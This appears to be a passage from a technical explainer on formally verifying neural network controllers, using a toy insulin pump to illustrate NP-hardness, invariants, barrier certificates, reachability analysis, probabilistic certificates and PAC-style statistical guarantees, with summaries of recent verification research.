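The verifier can split either the range of an input or the state of a neuron, treating "active" and "inactive" as separate cases. Splitting inputs works well when there are few of them. Halving the range of each of five inputs produces 32 parts, but doing the same with 25 inputs produces over 33 million. Splitting neurons avoids this dependence on the number of inputs, but n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, or about a quadrillion for fifty neurons. The verifier can skip any neuron that stays active, or stays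 inactive, throughout the input region X. When X is narrow, most neurons stay in one state, which is one reason proofs over broad ranges take much longer.

Better engineering can reduce the number of splits, but it probably can't remove the exponential worst case. Landers and Doryab credit Katz and colleagues (2017) with proving that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard, so a fast method for all such networks would also give a fast method for every problem in NP, a large class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

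The proof builds logical formulas out of neurons. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Then 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) computes "a or b or c", since it equals 1 if at least one of them is true and 0 if all three are false. Replacing a with 1 − a gives "not a". A network can compute many such clauses from the same inputs and add up the results, and the sum reaches the number of clauses only if some assignment of true and false satisfies all of them. A few more neurons handle inputs strictly between 0 and 1. Deciding whether the network's output can reach that number therefore means deciding whether such an assignment exists, which is a standard example of a hard problem in NP.

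NP-hardness describes the worst case, and a network trained only to choose doses has not been built to encode a hard logic problem. The result also applies only to verifiers that always reach an answer. A single pass of interval or linear bounds is fast even on a large network, though it may not settle whether the property holds. Engineers usually set a time limit, and the verifier returns "unknown" if it runs out.

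### Rice's theorem

In 1953, Henry Rice published a different result from the theory of computation, now known as Rice's theorem. It concerns properties of what a program computes, not how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. This may seem to rule out verification altogether.

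The theorem depends on programs that may run forever. Suppose a program runs an arbitrary computation and then, if that computation ever ends, gives an unsafe dose. An algorithm that could always determine whether such programs are safe could also determine whether an arbitrary computation ever ends, and Alan Turing had already proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

A fixed ReLU network, by contrast, always stops after a set number of additions, multiplications and ReLUs. With n neurons, its inputs fall into at most 2ⁿ regions, and within each region the output is a linear function of the input. If linear inequalities describe X and Y, a verifier can check the regions one by one and must eventually finish. For a large network this could take longer than the age of the universe, but Rice's theorem doesn't address running time.

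Even for ordinary programs, the theorem rules out only a single algorithm that works on all of them. Engineers can still write a particular program so that they can prove it safe. A language model that can run code and store unlimited notes can in principle perform any computation, so no general procedure can decide every question about what such systems will do. But the gateway that checks the assistant's tool calls can still be a short program that engineers can prove safe.

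### The direction of insulin's effect

Some insulin controllers choose a dose using a neural network that predicts glucose. With all other inputs unchanged, more insulin should never raise the predicted glucose. If the network violates this property, the controller might respond to a prediction of low glucose by giving more insulin to raise it.

In *Conformance verification for neural network models of glucose-insulin dynamics*, Kushner and colleagues (2020) used range propagation, a form of bounding, to check this property on several representative kinds of network. They trained and tested the networks on data from real patients with type 1 diabetes. They found that standard training produced networks that violated the property even though their predictions were highly accurate.

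A predictor can be accurate on average and still be wrong about the effect of large doses. Suppose a small predictor computes g − 40·ReLU(i) + 60·ReLU(i − 4), where g is current glucose and i is the dose in units. Each extra unit lowers the prediction by 40 up to a dose of four units, but raises it by 20 beyond that, because the last neuron becomes active. The predictor therefore gives g − 160 for four units and g − 120 for six. If the patient's records contain hardly any doses above four units, this error barely affects the average accuracy.

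To check the direction, a verifier can bound the slope, or how fast the prediction changes with the dose. For doses between 0 and 3, the last neuron is inactive, so the slope is −40 and the property holds. For doses between 0 and 6, the slope lies between −40 and +20, so the bound neither proves nor disproves the property. If the verifier splits this range at 4, the slope is +20 everywhere in the upper part, so any two different doses there form a counterexample.

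Kushner and colleagues warn that networks tend to learn patterns from the conditions in which the data was collected. Meals are a likely source of such patterns in diabetes. People take insulin before they eat, and the food then raises their glucose. A network that has data on the insulin but incomplete information about the food can learn that insulin comes before a rise. Test data from the same patients contains the same pattern, so the mistake may even improve the network's measured accuracy.

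They also proposed a way to train networks that satisfy the property, and reported that it reduces accuracy only slightly. This is the study's most useful result for a pump maker, who needs a network that passes verification as well as a way to reject those that fail. One general way to ensure that raising an input can move the output in only one direction is to restrict the signs of the weights. If every path from the insulin input to the output contains an odd number of negative weights, more insulin can never raise the prediction, whatever the sizes of the weights. An adaptive pump could then keep learning the sizes while the signs stayed fixed.

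The property covers only the direction of the effect. A predictor would satisfy it even if it predicted that ten units of insulin lower glucose by only 1 mg/dL, and a controller that relied on this prediction could give far too much insulin. The property also applies only to the predictor, so proving it doesn't show that the controller uses the predictions well.

*The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction in diabetes* (2023), which cites the study, analyses glucose predictors with SHAP, a technique that estimates how much each input contributed to a particular prediction. SHAP can reveal that an input pushed a prediction in the wrong direction, but checking some predictions this way can't rule out the same error in others.

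### Broad ranges and the size of the network

Many proofs about learned policies cover only a small neighbourhood around one chosen input. For an insulin pump, that might be a glucose reading of 150, give or take 2, with every other reading nearly fixed. Someone has to choose these inputs, and the policy can still fail on inputs that no proof covers. In *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026) tried to prove properties over the whole range in which a policy operates.

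The main example is Pensieve, a neural network that chooses the quality of the next few seconds of a video stream. Its task resembles the pump's, since it reads 25 numbers describing the recent past and makes one choice at regular intervals. One property requires that a small rise in the measured connection speed doesn't sharply lower the video quality.

Zangooei and colleagues express this by comparing two copies of the same policy π, one given input x and the other a slightly changed input x + s. The property limits how far π(x + s) may fall below π(x), for every x in the range and every permitted s. Pensieve scores each of its six quality levels and picks the one with the highest score, but over a broad range of inputs, that level can't be known in advance. The researchers therefore list every forbidden pair of choices, such as the highest level before the change and the third-lowest after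 it. For each pair, a solver searches for an input that produces both choices. The property holds exactly when no forbidden pair is possible.

They ran these queries on two versions of Pensieve, with 103,174 and 27,142 parameters (the weights and other numbers set by training). Both versions earned nearly the same reward throughout training, but the smaller one gave about 45% fewer "unknown" results with a limit of ten minutes per query. This is a good reason to choose the smaller of two pump policies that work equally well. Using several verifiers also helped. For about 60% of the queries resolved on the larger network, only one of the two applicable verifiers found an answer.

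Most queries had a definite answer when Zangooei and colleagues used the middle 60% or 80% of each input's range, while the full range produced many more timeouts. The restricted ranges cover a much smaller share of the input space than those percentages. Six of the 25 inputs record which quality levels are available, and the researchers assume that all of them are available. If the other 19 inputs each keep 60% of their range, they cover about 0.006% of the full volume, and if they keep 80%, they cover about 1.4%.

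Volume is an incomplete measure of a proof's coverage, since some combinations of inputs never occur in practice. But the excluded edges can be where safety matters. Restricting inputs to the middle 60% of their ranges leaves out a nearly empty video buffer, when a bad choice is most likely to interrupt playback. The same restriction in a proof about an insulin pump would leave out very low glucose.

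The properties are also fairly lenient. For Pensieve, only a drop of three or more quality levels counts as a violation. A policy could lower the quality by two levels after one small rise in network speed and by another two after the next, and still pass. A clinician would have to set the tolerance for a pump, because a step that video viewers hardly notice could correspond to a dangerous change in dose.

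Even with these lenient limits, the verifiers found serious failures. Zangooei and colleagues also studied CMARS, a policy that divides radio capacity among groups of mobile users. Its neural networks have only about 2,000 to 4,000 parameters. In one counterexample, changing the inputs by 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 raised the allocation from 3 units to 29, in a policy with 30 possible levels. The mobile network had little traffic and few active devices at the time. Random tests could easily miss such a case. A similar failure in a dosing policy would mean that ordinary sensor noise could trigger a huge overdose.

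Small networks were easier to check, but not necessarily safe. For the CMARS networks with two hidden layers, one solver decided every query. Adding a third layer caused timeouts, and in the version with 15 levels it also increased the number of violations. Further training of Pensieve sometimes broke a property that an earlier version had satisfied.

### What verifiers can handle

Since 2020, researchers have compared their verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest edition, held in Lisbon. The previous year's benchmark list shows in detail which networks researchers consider worth attempting.

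*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that seven tools competed on 25 benchmarks. A tool gained 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample, lost 150 for each wrong answer, and scored nothing for a timeout. α,β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier that computes linear bounds on graphics processors and adjusts the slopes of those bounds to tighten them, won the competition. *Clip-and-Verify*, by its developers Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, describes α,β-CROWN as the winner of every edition from 2021 to 2025.

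The table shows some of the benchmarks. Its last column counts the tools whose developers list that benchmark among those they entered.

| Task | Type of network | Parameters | Inputs | Tools entered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | Fully connected | 4,000 | 30 | 7 |
| Aircraft collision detection | Fully connected | 13,000 | 5 | 7 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | Convolutional | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 7 |
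| Small-image classification | Convolutional, residual | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 5 |
| Image generation | Convolutional and transformer | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 5 |
| Photo classification (VGGNet-16) | Convolutional | 138 million | about 150,000 | 4 |
| Small-image classification (ViT) | Transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 2 |

Tools attempted to verify networks of these sizes but did not necessarily prove their properties. The scores don't show how many properties were proved either, because the best tool on each benchmark receives 100 points regardless of how many problems it solves.

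Size alone is also a poor measure of difficulty, because a proof about a huge network can be feasible if the claim is narrow enough. The photo classifier has 138 million parameters, but in some of its problems only one pixel changes, so X has very few dimensions. The image generator has up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs.

The type of network also affects how hard a proof is. The transformers in the ViT benchmark are among the smaller networks in the competition, yet only two tools entered it. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, multiply quantities that all depend on the input, which makes tight bounds harder to compute than for ReLU alone. The benchmark uses shallow, narrow transformers with one of the usual components replaced by a simpler one, and they classify only about 60% of test images correctly. The task is to prove that the classification stays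 the same when each pixel changes by at most 1/255 of its range.

Designers of policies sometimes have to make similar concessions. Zangooei and colleagues found that one of their three verifiers couldn't process Pensieve because of how the network divides its inputs. For a third policy, which controls how fast a computer sends data, they used a version with ReLU because many verifiers don't support the original smooth function. This version performed about as well as the original.

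A dosing network for the pump can fit comfortably within these limits. It needs perhaps a few dozen inputs and several thousand parameters, and its designer can choose ReLU from the start. Proofs over moderately broad ranges are realistic for such a network, though proofs over the full range may still time out.

### Language models

The assistant's model is far outside this range. *BEAVER* (2025) proposes a verifier for language models and tests it on models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The smallest has about 50,000 times as many parameters as the larger ViT network and about 30 times as many as the photo classifier, which was the largest network in the 2025 competition.

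The number of possible inputs is a separate problem. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 tokens, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a sound verifier that can only run the model and observe its outputs may have to try every one.

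A verifier that examines the weights can bound the model's output without trying each text, but this works best when X is a small region around a known input. Text rarely has such a region, because changing one word, such as "accept" to "decline", can reverse what the assistant should do. Training the model so that its output changes only slowly as the input changes would make bounds easier to compute, but *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that this reduces the model's ability too much and gives only weak guarantees.

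The same paper recommends restricting the inputs to a set with a known structure. Suppose the assistant accepts requests only in the form "Move [meeting] to [day]", with 200 meetings and five days. If the model's output is deterministic and nothing else in its input varies, we can prove the property for that set by checking it on all 1,000 possible requests. Such a proof could be useful for a fixed menu of commands, but not for the mail the assistant reads, since strangers can write whatever they like.

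*BEAVER* instead limits which replies the verifier has to consider. A language model assigns a probability to each possible reply, and the verifier checks every sequence of tokens whose probability exceeds a chosen tolerance. This is manageable because at most 1,000 complete replies to a prompt can each have a probability of at least 0.001. In tests on leaks of private data, insecure code and toxic text, *BEAVER* found provable risk in up to 7.6 times as many prompts as a sound sampling-based method did with the same computing budget.

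This is an advance in finding dangerous prompts, but it's much weaker than a proof that the assistant never leaks private mail. A long reply can have millions of slightly different wordings whose individual probabilities are below the tolerance but add up to most of the total probability. The result also covers only the prompts the verifier examines.

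## Proving behaviour over time

Proofs about single decisions do not rule out permitted doses adding up to a harmful total. A small calculation shows how this can happen.

### Safe doses that add up to harm

The following toy insulin pump is an arithmetic example, not a medical model. Each unit of insulin lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL, all at once, one hour after the pump delivers it. Nothing else changes glucose. Every five minutes, the pump delivers 0.3 units if glucose is above 180 mg/dL and nothing otherwise.

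Each dose is safe on its own. It lowers glucose by 12, and the pump gives it only when glucose is above 180, so one dose can't take glucose below 168. A verifier that checked each decision separately would pass this rule for every possible reading.

Suppose glucose starts at 200. No insulin acts during the first hour, so glucose stays at 200 and the pump gives twelve doses. At the one-hour mark the first dose acts and glucose falls to 188, which is still above 180, so the pump gives a thirteenth. Five minutes later glucose is at 176 and the pump stops. By then it has delivered 3.9 units, enough to lower glucose by 156, so the wearer's glucose falls to 44 by the end of the second hour.

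Something similar has happened with real neural networks built for ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, report that several groups verified input-output properties of these networks. Later work still found flight paths on which the networks led to near mid-air collisions.

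### A cap and an invariant

The toy pump needs to take account of active insulin, which is insulin it has delivered but which has not yet acted. Suppose it now refuses any dose that would bring active insulin above 2 units. To prove that this works, define

V = glucose − 40 × active insulin

V is the level glucose will end up at if the pump gives nothing more. The table shows both versions of the pump starting from a glucose of 200, with values taken just after each decision.

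| Minutes | Glucose, no cap | Active units | V | Glucose, with cap | Active units | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0.3 | 188 | 200 | 0.3 | 188 |
| 30 | 200 | 2.1 | 116 | 200 | 1.8 | 128 |
| 60 | 188 | 3.6 | 44 | 188 | 1.8 | 116 |
| 90 | 116 | 1.8 | 44 | 128 | 0.3 | 116 |
| 120 | 44 | 0 | 44 | 116 | 0 | 116 |

Without the cap, V has already dropped to 44 after an hour, when glucose itself still looks too high.

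Only two kinds of event can change the state of the capped pump and its wearer:

- *Insulin acts.* If u units act, glucose falls by 40u and active insulin falls by u. The two changes cancel, so V stays the same.
- *The pump gives a dose.* It does so only if glucose is above 180 and active insulin will be at most 2 units afterwards. V is then above 180 − 40 × 2 = 100.

So if V starts at 100 or more, it never falls below 100. Active insulin is never negative, so glucose is never lower than V and also stays at 100 or more, however long the pump runs.

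The condition V ≥ 100 is an invariant, meaning that it is true at the start and no step can make it false. The more obvious condition, glucose ≥ 100, is not an invariant, because a wearer at 110 with 2 units active satisfies it but will be at 30 an hour later. A proof over time often needs a stronger condition than the one people care about, and finding it is usually the hard part.

V is also a simple example of a barrier certificate. In general, a barrier certificate is a function V with a level c such that V is at least c in every starting state and below c in every unsafe state, and no step takes V from c or above to below c. A verifier can check all three conditions by examining single states and single steps, and together they prove that the system never reaches an unsafe state, however long it runs.

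A pump that never gave any insulin would pass this proof too. We can also use V to show that the toy pump treats high glucose. While glucose stays above 180, the pump gives at least one dose an hour, because after an hour without doses no insulin is active and the cap can't block the next one. Each dose lowers V by 12, and V can't fall below 100. From a starting glucose of 300, the pump can give at most 16 doses, so glucose can't stay above 180 forever. In fact the pump gives 15, and glucose reaches 180 after two and a quarter hours. Control engineers use the same idea to prove that a system settles where it should. They find a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling until the system gets there.

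### When the wearer doesn't match the model

The proof assumes that only insulin lowers the wearer's glucose, and by exactly 40 per unit. Exercise can breach the lower limit because it lowers glucose and V together, whereas meals raise V. Suppose the wearer is at 181 with 1.7 units still active from a manual dose. The pump may add 0.3 units, which leaves V at 101. A run that lowers glucose by 35 then takes the wearer to 66, below the usual threshold of 70 for low blood glucose. Any exercise that lowers glucose by more than 30 can take the wearer below that threshold.

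The wearer may also be more sensitive to insulin than in the model. If a unit really lowers glucose by 60 mg/dL, the same 2 active units take the wearer from 181 to 61. The limit is 55 mg/dL per unit, since 180 − 2 × 55 = 70.

These errors add up. If the true sensitivity is s, the sensor reads up to r too high, and exercise lowers glucose by e after the last dose, the proof guarantees only that glucose stays above 180 − r − 2s − e, provided the wearer starts safely. With a sensitivity of 45, a sensor error of 10 and a 15-point drop from exercise, that lower bound is 65. None of the three errors alone would bring the bound below 85.

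The cap also depends on correct timing. Suppose the wearer's insulin takes two hours to act, but the pump still counts it as used up after one. The pump gives six doses, waits, and then gives six more as the earlier ones drop out of its count, although none has acted yet. It gives a thirteenth at two hours, and the wearer ends up at 44, the same as without the cap.

A real pump can't observe active insulin either. In *A Data-Driven Approach to Artificial Pancreas Verification and Synthesis*, Kushner, Bortz and colleagues (2018) calculate it from a typical curve for the population, because measuring one patient's own curve can be quite intrusive. Their curve peaks after 75 minutes and ends after three hours. In *Formal Verification of a Multi-Basal Insulin Infusion Control Model*, Chen, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan (2017) describe insulin whose effect peaks after two hours and can last for seven.

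With a stricter cap of 1 unit, the toy pump would be safe for sensitivities up to 110. But no more than 1 unit could then act in any hour, so glucose in a wearer of ordinary sensitivity would fall by at most 40 an hour instead of 80. High glucose, which is also harmful, could take longer to correct. An adaptive pump could estimate each wearer's sensitivity and set the cap to match, but the proof would then depend on the estimate.

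### Following every trajectory

V was easy to guess because the toy body is so simple. For a realistic model, verifiers often compute directly which states the system can reach. This is reachability analysis. Let S₀ be the set of starting states, π the policy and f the environment model, which gives the next state. Then

Sᵢ₊₁ = { f(s, π(s)) : s in Sᵢ }

Take the toy pump without its cap, and let glucose start anywhere from 170 to 200. The verifier works in cycles:

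1. It splits the current set wherever the policy's decision changes. Here the part from 170 to 180 gets no insulin, and the part above 180 gets 0.3 units.
2. It moves each part one step forward through the model.
3. It drops any part that lies entirely inside another, as long as this loses no information.
4. It checks whether any part overlaps the unsafe region. If not, it starts the next cycle.

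The upper part stays whole for an hour. It splits again when the first dose acts, because only wearers who started above 192 get a thirteenth dose. After 21 cycles, or 105 minutes, glucose in one part falls below 70 and the verifier reports a violation. If the verifier had stopped after 20 cycles, it would have passed the pump.

With a realistic model, the exact sets soon have complicated shapes, so the verifier encloses each one in a simpler shape such as a box, which is a range for every variable. A box can contain states that never occur. In the toy model, a box around both parts of the set after the first cycle covers glucose from 170 to 200 and active insulin from 0 to 0.3, so it includes a wearer at 170 with 0.3 units active, which never occurs. The excess tends to grow with each step, so a reported violation may be a false alarm, as with loose bounds on a single output.

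### One night, one virtual patient

Chen and colleagues used this method to verify an insulin controller over a whole night. The controller has no learned part. It is called *multi-basal* because it switches between five preset rates of basal insulin, the steady background supply, as the sensor reading crosses certain thresholds. They represented the body with the Dalla Man model, which has ten equations for glucose and insulin in different parts of the body. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts this model as a replacement for animal trials.

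In their scenario, the patient starts with a glucose between 120 and 160, eats a meal with 50 to 90 grams of carbohydrate, and then eats nothing for twelve hours. Each sensor reading may be wrong by up to 10 mg/dL in either direction. The controller acts every five minutes, so the verifier has to follow 144 cycles. The analyses took between 223 and 316 seconds each.

Chen and colleagues tried two sets of insulin rates and proved that glucose never falls below 70 with either. They couldn't rule out glucose rising above 300 with the lower rates, although none of their simulations went that high. With the higher rates, they proved that it also stays below 300. The further requirement that glucose be between 70 and 180 during the last two hours failed in both cases.

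It is impressive that such a proof is possible with realistic delays and noise. But the equations use a single published set of parameters, so the proof covers only one patient, and that patient doesn't exercise. Chen and colleagues also replaced the meal equations with a simpler curve without proving a bound on the difference. They argue, fairly, that the original equations only approximate laboratory measurements anyway, and every theorem about a body has a similar limitation.

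The 2018 study by Kushner and colleagues starts from the patient instead. They point out that settings which are safe for one person may be dangerous for another. Clinicians tune these controllers by hand, starting from a rule of thumb, and often spend months on corrections. Kushner and colleagues fitted models to the records of 50 patients, with 40 nights for each. Every model predicts a range of glucose values, and the researchers then used reachability analysis to see how a known control algorithm would behave over five hours. One of the models for the first patient is:

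G(t + 30) = 0.29 G(t − 30) + 0.81 G(t) − 10.98 I(t − 30) + error, with the error between −41.50 and 39.86

Here G is glucose, I is active insulin and times are in minutes. If a patient's glucose has been steady at 120 and one unit of insulin was active half an hour ago, the model allows a glucose level from about 80 to 161 half an hour from now. Kushner and colleagues combine several models with different time lags, which narrows the range but raises the chance that the true value lies outside it. They treat each model's range as containing 99% of outcomes, so the combined range from five models contains at least 95%. An analysis of "every trajectory" therefore covers only the trajectories within a statistical range.

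They predicted that new settings could improve control for 82% of the patients, but did not try the settings on anyone. They also built the models only from nights when the patient hadn't needed sugar to treat low glucose, because the records didn't say how much carbohydrate patients took on the other nights.

### High reward, no proof

Reachability analysis also works on learned policies, and it can expose failures in policies that perform well on average. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) studied decision-tree policies, which choose an action through a series of threshold tests. Trees suit this analysis because a verifier can split a box exactly along the thresholds.

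One of their tasks is CartPole, a standard exercise in which the policy moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The policy earns a point for each step, up to 500, until the pole falls or the cart leaves its track, so the reward measures exactly what the safety property requires. König and colleagues picked six policies that averaged at least 490 points and tried to prove that each stays safe for 200 steps. They could not prove this for any of the six, and for one policy the proof covered only 27 steps.

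Some of these failures may reflect the verifier's limits, since it can raise false alarms or run out of memory. But the researchers found actual runs in which two of the policies fail before step 200. One did so from only 12 of 100 million random starting states, so an ordinary test of 1,000 runs would almost certainly miss the problem. An insulin pump that failed on 12 nights in 100 million could still be expected to fail about four times a year across 100,000 wearers. All six policies passed a check of the first 10 steps, which is as far as earlier proofs for tree policies on CartPole had gone.

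*VESPA* uses failed proofs to guide training. When the verifier finds a set of states that breaks the property, König and colleagues trace the set back through the recorded actions, by 10 steps on CartPole, and start half of the new training runs from there. Starting from the failing states would be too late for the agent to learn anything. In the toy pump, for example, no dose can raise a glucose of 60. König and colleagues then verify the retrained policy, keep it only if the proof has not got worse, and repeat. For comparison, they ran the same loop with ordinary starting states only.

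In the other task, MountainCarContinuous, the agent has to reach a goal rather than stay safe at every step. A car must drive back and forth in a valley until it has enough speed to reach the top of a hill, and "safe" here means it gets there within 200 steps from every permitted start.

| | CartPole | MountainCarContinuous |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 48 | 60 |
| Before | 63.8 steps proved on average | 55.7% of starting regions proved on average |
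| After, with counterexamples | at least 92.7 steps | 53 runs proved safe from every start |
| After, with ordinary starts | at least 85.2 steps | 46 runs proved safe from every start |
| Average reward, with counterexamples | from 496 to 423 | from 84 to 92 |

Much of the improvement comes from repeated training and checking, since the loop with ordinary starts does fairly well too. Counterexamples mainly make the loop faster. On CartPole, two rounds with them achieved as much as ten with ordinary starts. No CartPole policy had a proof covering all 200 steps, and 40 of the 48 runs ended because the verifier ran out of memory, which is why the table uses "at least". The drop in reward on CartPole is a real drawback. König and colleagues think it probably comes from ending training runs at step 200, while the reward counts 500 steps.

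CartPole's state has only four variables, and both tasks follow known equations with no randomness. A pump wearer offers neither advantage.

### From an envelope to a network

The toy pump's invariant covers unlimited time without following any trajectories. VerSAILLE, a method by Teuber and colleagues, extends this kind of proof to a neural network. Their main example is a car following another car that drives at constant speed.

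An engineer first writes a control envelope, a rule that defines which actions are allowed in each state without choosing one. For a car, the envelope always allows full braking and allows other actions if certain conditions hold. The engineer then uses KeYmaera X, a proof assistant for systems that combine software and physics, to prove that any controller inside the envelope avoids a crash. The proof requires an invariant that ensures an emergency stop will still work. Roughly, the gap between the cars must stay longer than v²/2B, where v is the speed at which they approach each other and B is the strongest braking.

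The remaining question is whether each of the network's decisions stays within the envelope. Software turns the envelope into a formula that relates each state to its permitted actions, and a network verifier searches for a state that satisfies the invariant but in which the network's action violates the formula. If no such state exists, the safety proof applies to the network for a trip of any length. The vancomycin proof described earlier divides the work in much the same way.

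For the toy pump, the envelope could allow any dose that leaves V at 100 or more. At a glucose of 150 with no active insulin, a network could then give any dose up to 1.25 units and learn which one suits the wearer best. The verifier would only have to check the network's dose for every combination of glucose and active insulin.

Fast network verifiers accept only linear conditions, so they cannot handle the term v² directly. Teuber and colleagues approximate the curves with straight lines, then test any counterexamples against the exact formula and discard the false ones.

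Of the two networks trained for the car, the larger chose unsafe actions on about 3% of its inputs, and some of these demonstrably led to crashes. After two more rounds of training, with some runs starting in the unsafe regions, it passed verification everywhere except at very small gaps, where the car would need a separate emergency brake.

Teuber and colleagues also compared their tool with four that follow trajectories. Their tool analysed the full range of states in 70 seconds and gave a result for unlimited time. The only other tool to prove anything took 711 seconds to show safety for a tenth of a second, on 0.009% of that range. The comparison is somewhat unequal, since the other tools don't require an engineer to supply an envelope and an invariant first. But the engineer does this work only once, and the proof can be reused for every retrained network as long as the model of the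 road stays the same.

### Learned certificates

Researchers may be unable to write down a suitable V for a complicated body model, so they can train a second neural network to act as the certificate. Training adjusts this network until the barrier or Lyapunov conditions hold at many sample states, and a verifier then searches all the other states for a violation. Any counterexample goes into the training data, and the loop repeats until the verifier can prove that none remain.

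It doesn't matter how the certificate was produced, because a bad one fails the check. But the check is hard because it involves the policy, the certificate and the environment model together. Marzari and colleagues conclude that certificate-based methods "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden".

If meals, exercise and sensor errors follow a probability distribution, there may be no level that V never crosses, so a different kind of certificate is needed, with conditions that apply to averages. A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present value, such as the money of a gambler who plays only fair or unfavourable games. If the gambler can't go into debt and starts with 1 euro, the chance of ever holding 100 euros is at most 1%, since otherwise the average would rise above 1. Likewise, if a supermartingale W is never negative, starts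 at 1 and is at least 100 in every unsafe state, the system has at most a 1% chance of ever becoming unsafe.

Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, obtain bounds of this kind without a certificate. They group states by which conditions on a list they satisfy, compute the highest chance of getting from a starting group to an unsafe one, and refine the groups whenever a counterexample turns out to be false.

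Supermartingales can also show that a system reaches a goal with probability 1. For this, W must fall by at least some fixed amount per step on average until the system arrives. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) prove that the value function already used in reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by reward, can provide such a W. The value function gives the total reward that a policy can expect from each state, with rewards multiplied by a discount factor γ below 1 for each step of delay. With a suitable reward, W = C − value is a valid certificate, where C is an upper limit on the value.

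In the example, a number starts at 100, and each step halves it and adds random noise between −0.1 and 0.1. The number should reach the range between −1 and 1 and stay there, without first dropping below −1. The policy gets a reward of 1 for every step after the number has settled, and nothing before. Settling takes seven steps from 100. With γ = 0.9, C is 10 and the policy's value at the start is 0.9⁷ × 10, or about 4.78, so W starts at 10 − 4.78 = 5.22. W is 4.69 one step later and keeps falling until it reaches 0.

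This reward requires knowing in advance where the system will settle. Abate and colleagues prove a similar theorem for a reward that depends only on the specification, with penalties for some states and large enough rewards for others. Both theorems assume the policy already satisfies the property with probability 1, and they need a bound on the average length of certain phases. They also concern the exact value function, but training normally produces an estimate. A small error in one state could violate a condition, so somebody still has to check the result.

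The experiments used a 20-by-20 grid on which the agent sometimes slips sideways, small enough to calculate the value function exactly. For each of eight specifications, Abate and colleagues compared a policy that satisfies it with one that doesn't. The certificate was valid for every satisfying policy and invalid for all the others, including one that met its specification 83% of the time. The researchers leave continuous states, which any model of glucose would need, to future work.

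## Guarantees that hold with a stated probability

A certificate for a random system bounds the chance of harm only if we know how likely each meal, run and sensor error is. Nobody knows these probabilities for a particular wearer, so engineers estimate them from data, which may be unrepresentative by chance. A guarantee based on data therefore needs two probabilities, one that harm occurs and one that the data are unrepresentative.

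### Failure rate and chance of error

Suppose an engineer tests a fixed pump policy on 300 nights, drawn at random from the nights it will face, and the pump never fails. The engineer can then claim with 95% confidence that the pump fails on at most 1% of nights.

The 1% is the tolerated failure rate, usually written ε. It applies to future nights, so the wearer may have a few bad nights a year even if the claim is true. The remaining 5% is the test's chance of error, δ. For example, the claim is false for a pump that fails on 1.2% of nights, but that pump would still get through 300 nights without a failure about one time in 37.

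Computer scientists call a guarantee with both numbers *probably approximately correct*, or PAC. "Probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to ε.

To interpret either number, we need to know what counts as a trial. Marzari and colleagues describe methods that treat sensor noise as random and bound how often a policy picks an unsafe action near a given reading. If each decision is a trial, a 1% failure rate at 288 decisions a day allows nearly three unsafe doses a day on average.

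### Three million clean decisions

The 300 nights come from the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n after n trials without a failure. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A clean record therefore rules out only failure rates that would have produced more than three failures, on average, in n trials.

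| Tolerated failure rate | Clean trials needed, δ = 5% | Clean trials needed, δ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 690 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,900 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 6.9 million |

Making δ fifty times smaller to gain confidence takes little more than twice as many trials, but making ε ten times smaller to guarantee a lower failure rate takes ten times as many.

One wearer would take about 28 years to produce 3 million decisions. Even then the calculation wouldn't apply, because the decisions are not independent. The dose at 3:05 depends on almost the same glucose, meal and active insulin as the dose at 3:00, so if one is safe, the other probably is too. If only whole days are independent, those years contain just over 10,000 trials, enough to bound the rate of bad days at about one in 3,500. The pump would also have to keep the same policy throughout, but an adaptive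 pump might change it every week.

A company with 100,000 wearers could collect 3 million decisions in two and a half hours. But the decisions would all come from the same afternoon, and the bound would apply to a wearer picked at random, not to each wearer.

### Seldonian algorithms

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, propose building the statistical test into the learning algorithm. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. A Seldonian algorithm must satisfy the constraint quoted earlier, Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ. It usually works in five steps:

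1. The user chooses δ and a measure g of undesirable behaviour, which is positive if a policy is unacceptable.
2. The algorithm splits the data into two parts.
3. It uses the first part to pick one candidate policy that should perform well and is likely to pass the test.
4. It uses the second part to calculate an upper bound on g for the candidate. The bound is correct with probability at least 1 − δ.
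5. If the bound is zero or less, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and the old policy can stay in place.

The user doesn't have to know which policies are dangerous, only how to recognise a bad outcome in a record.

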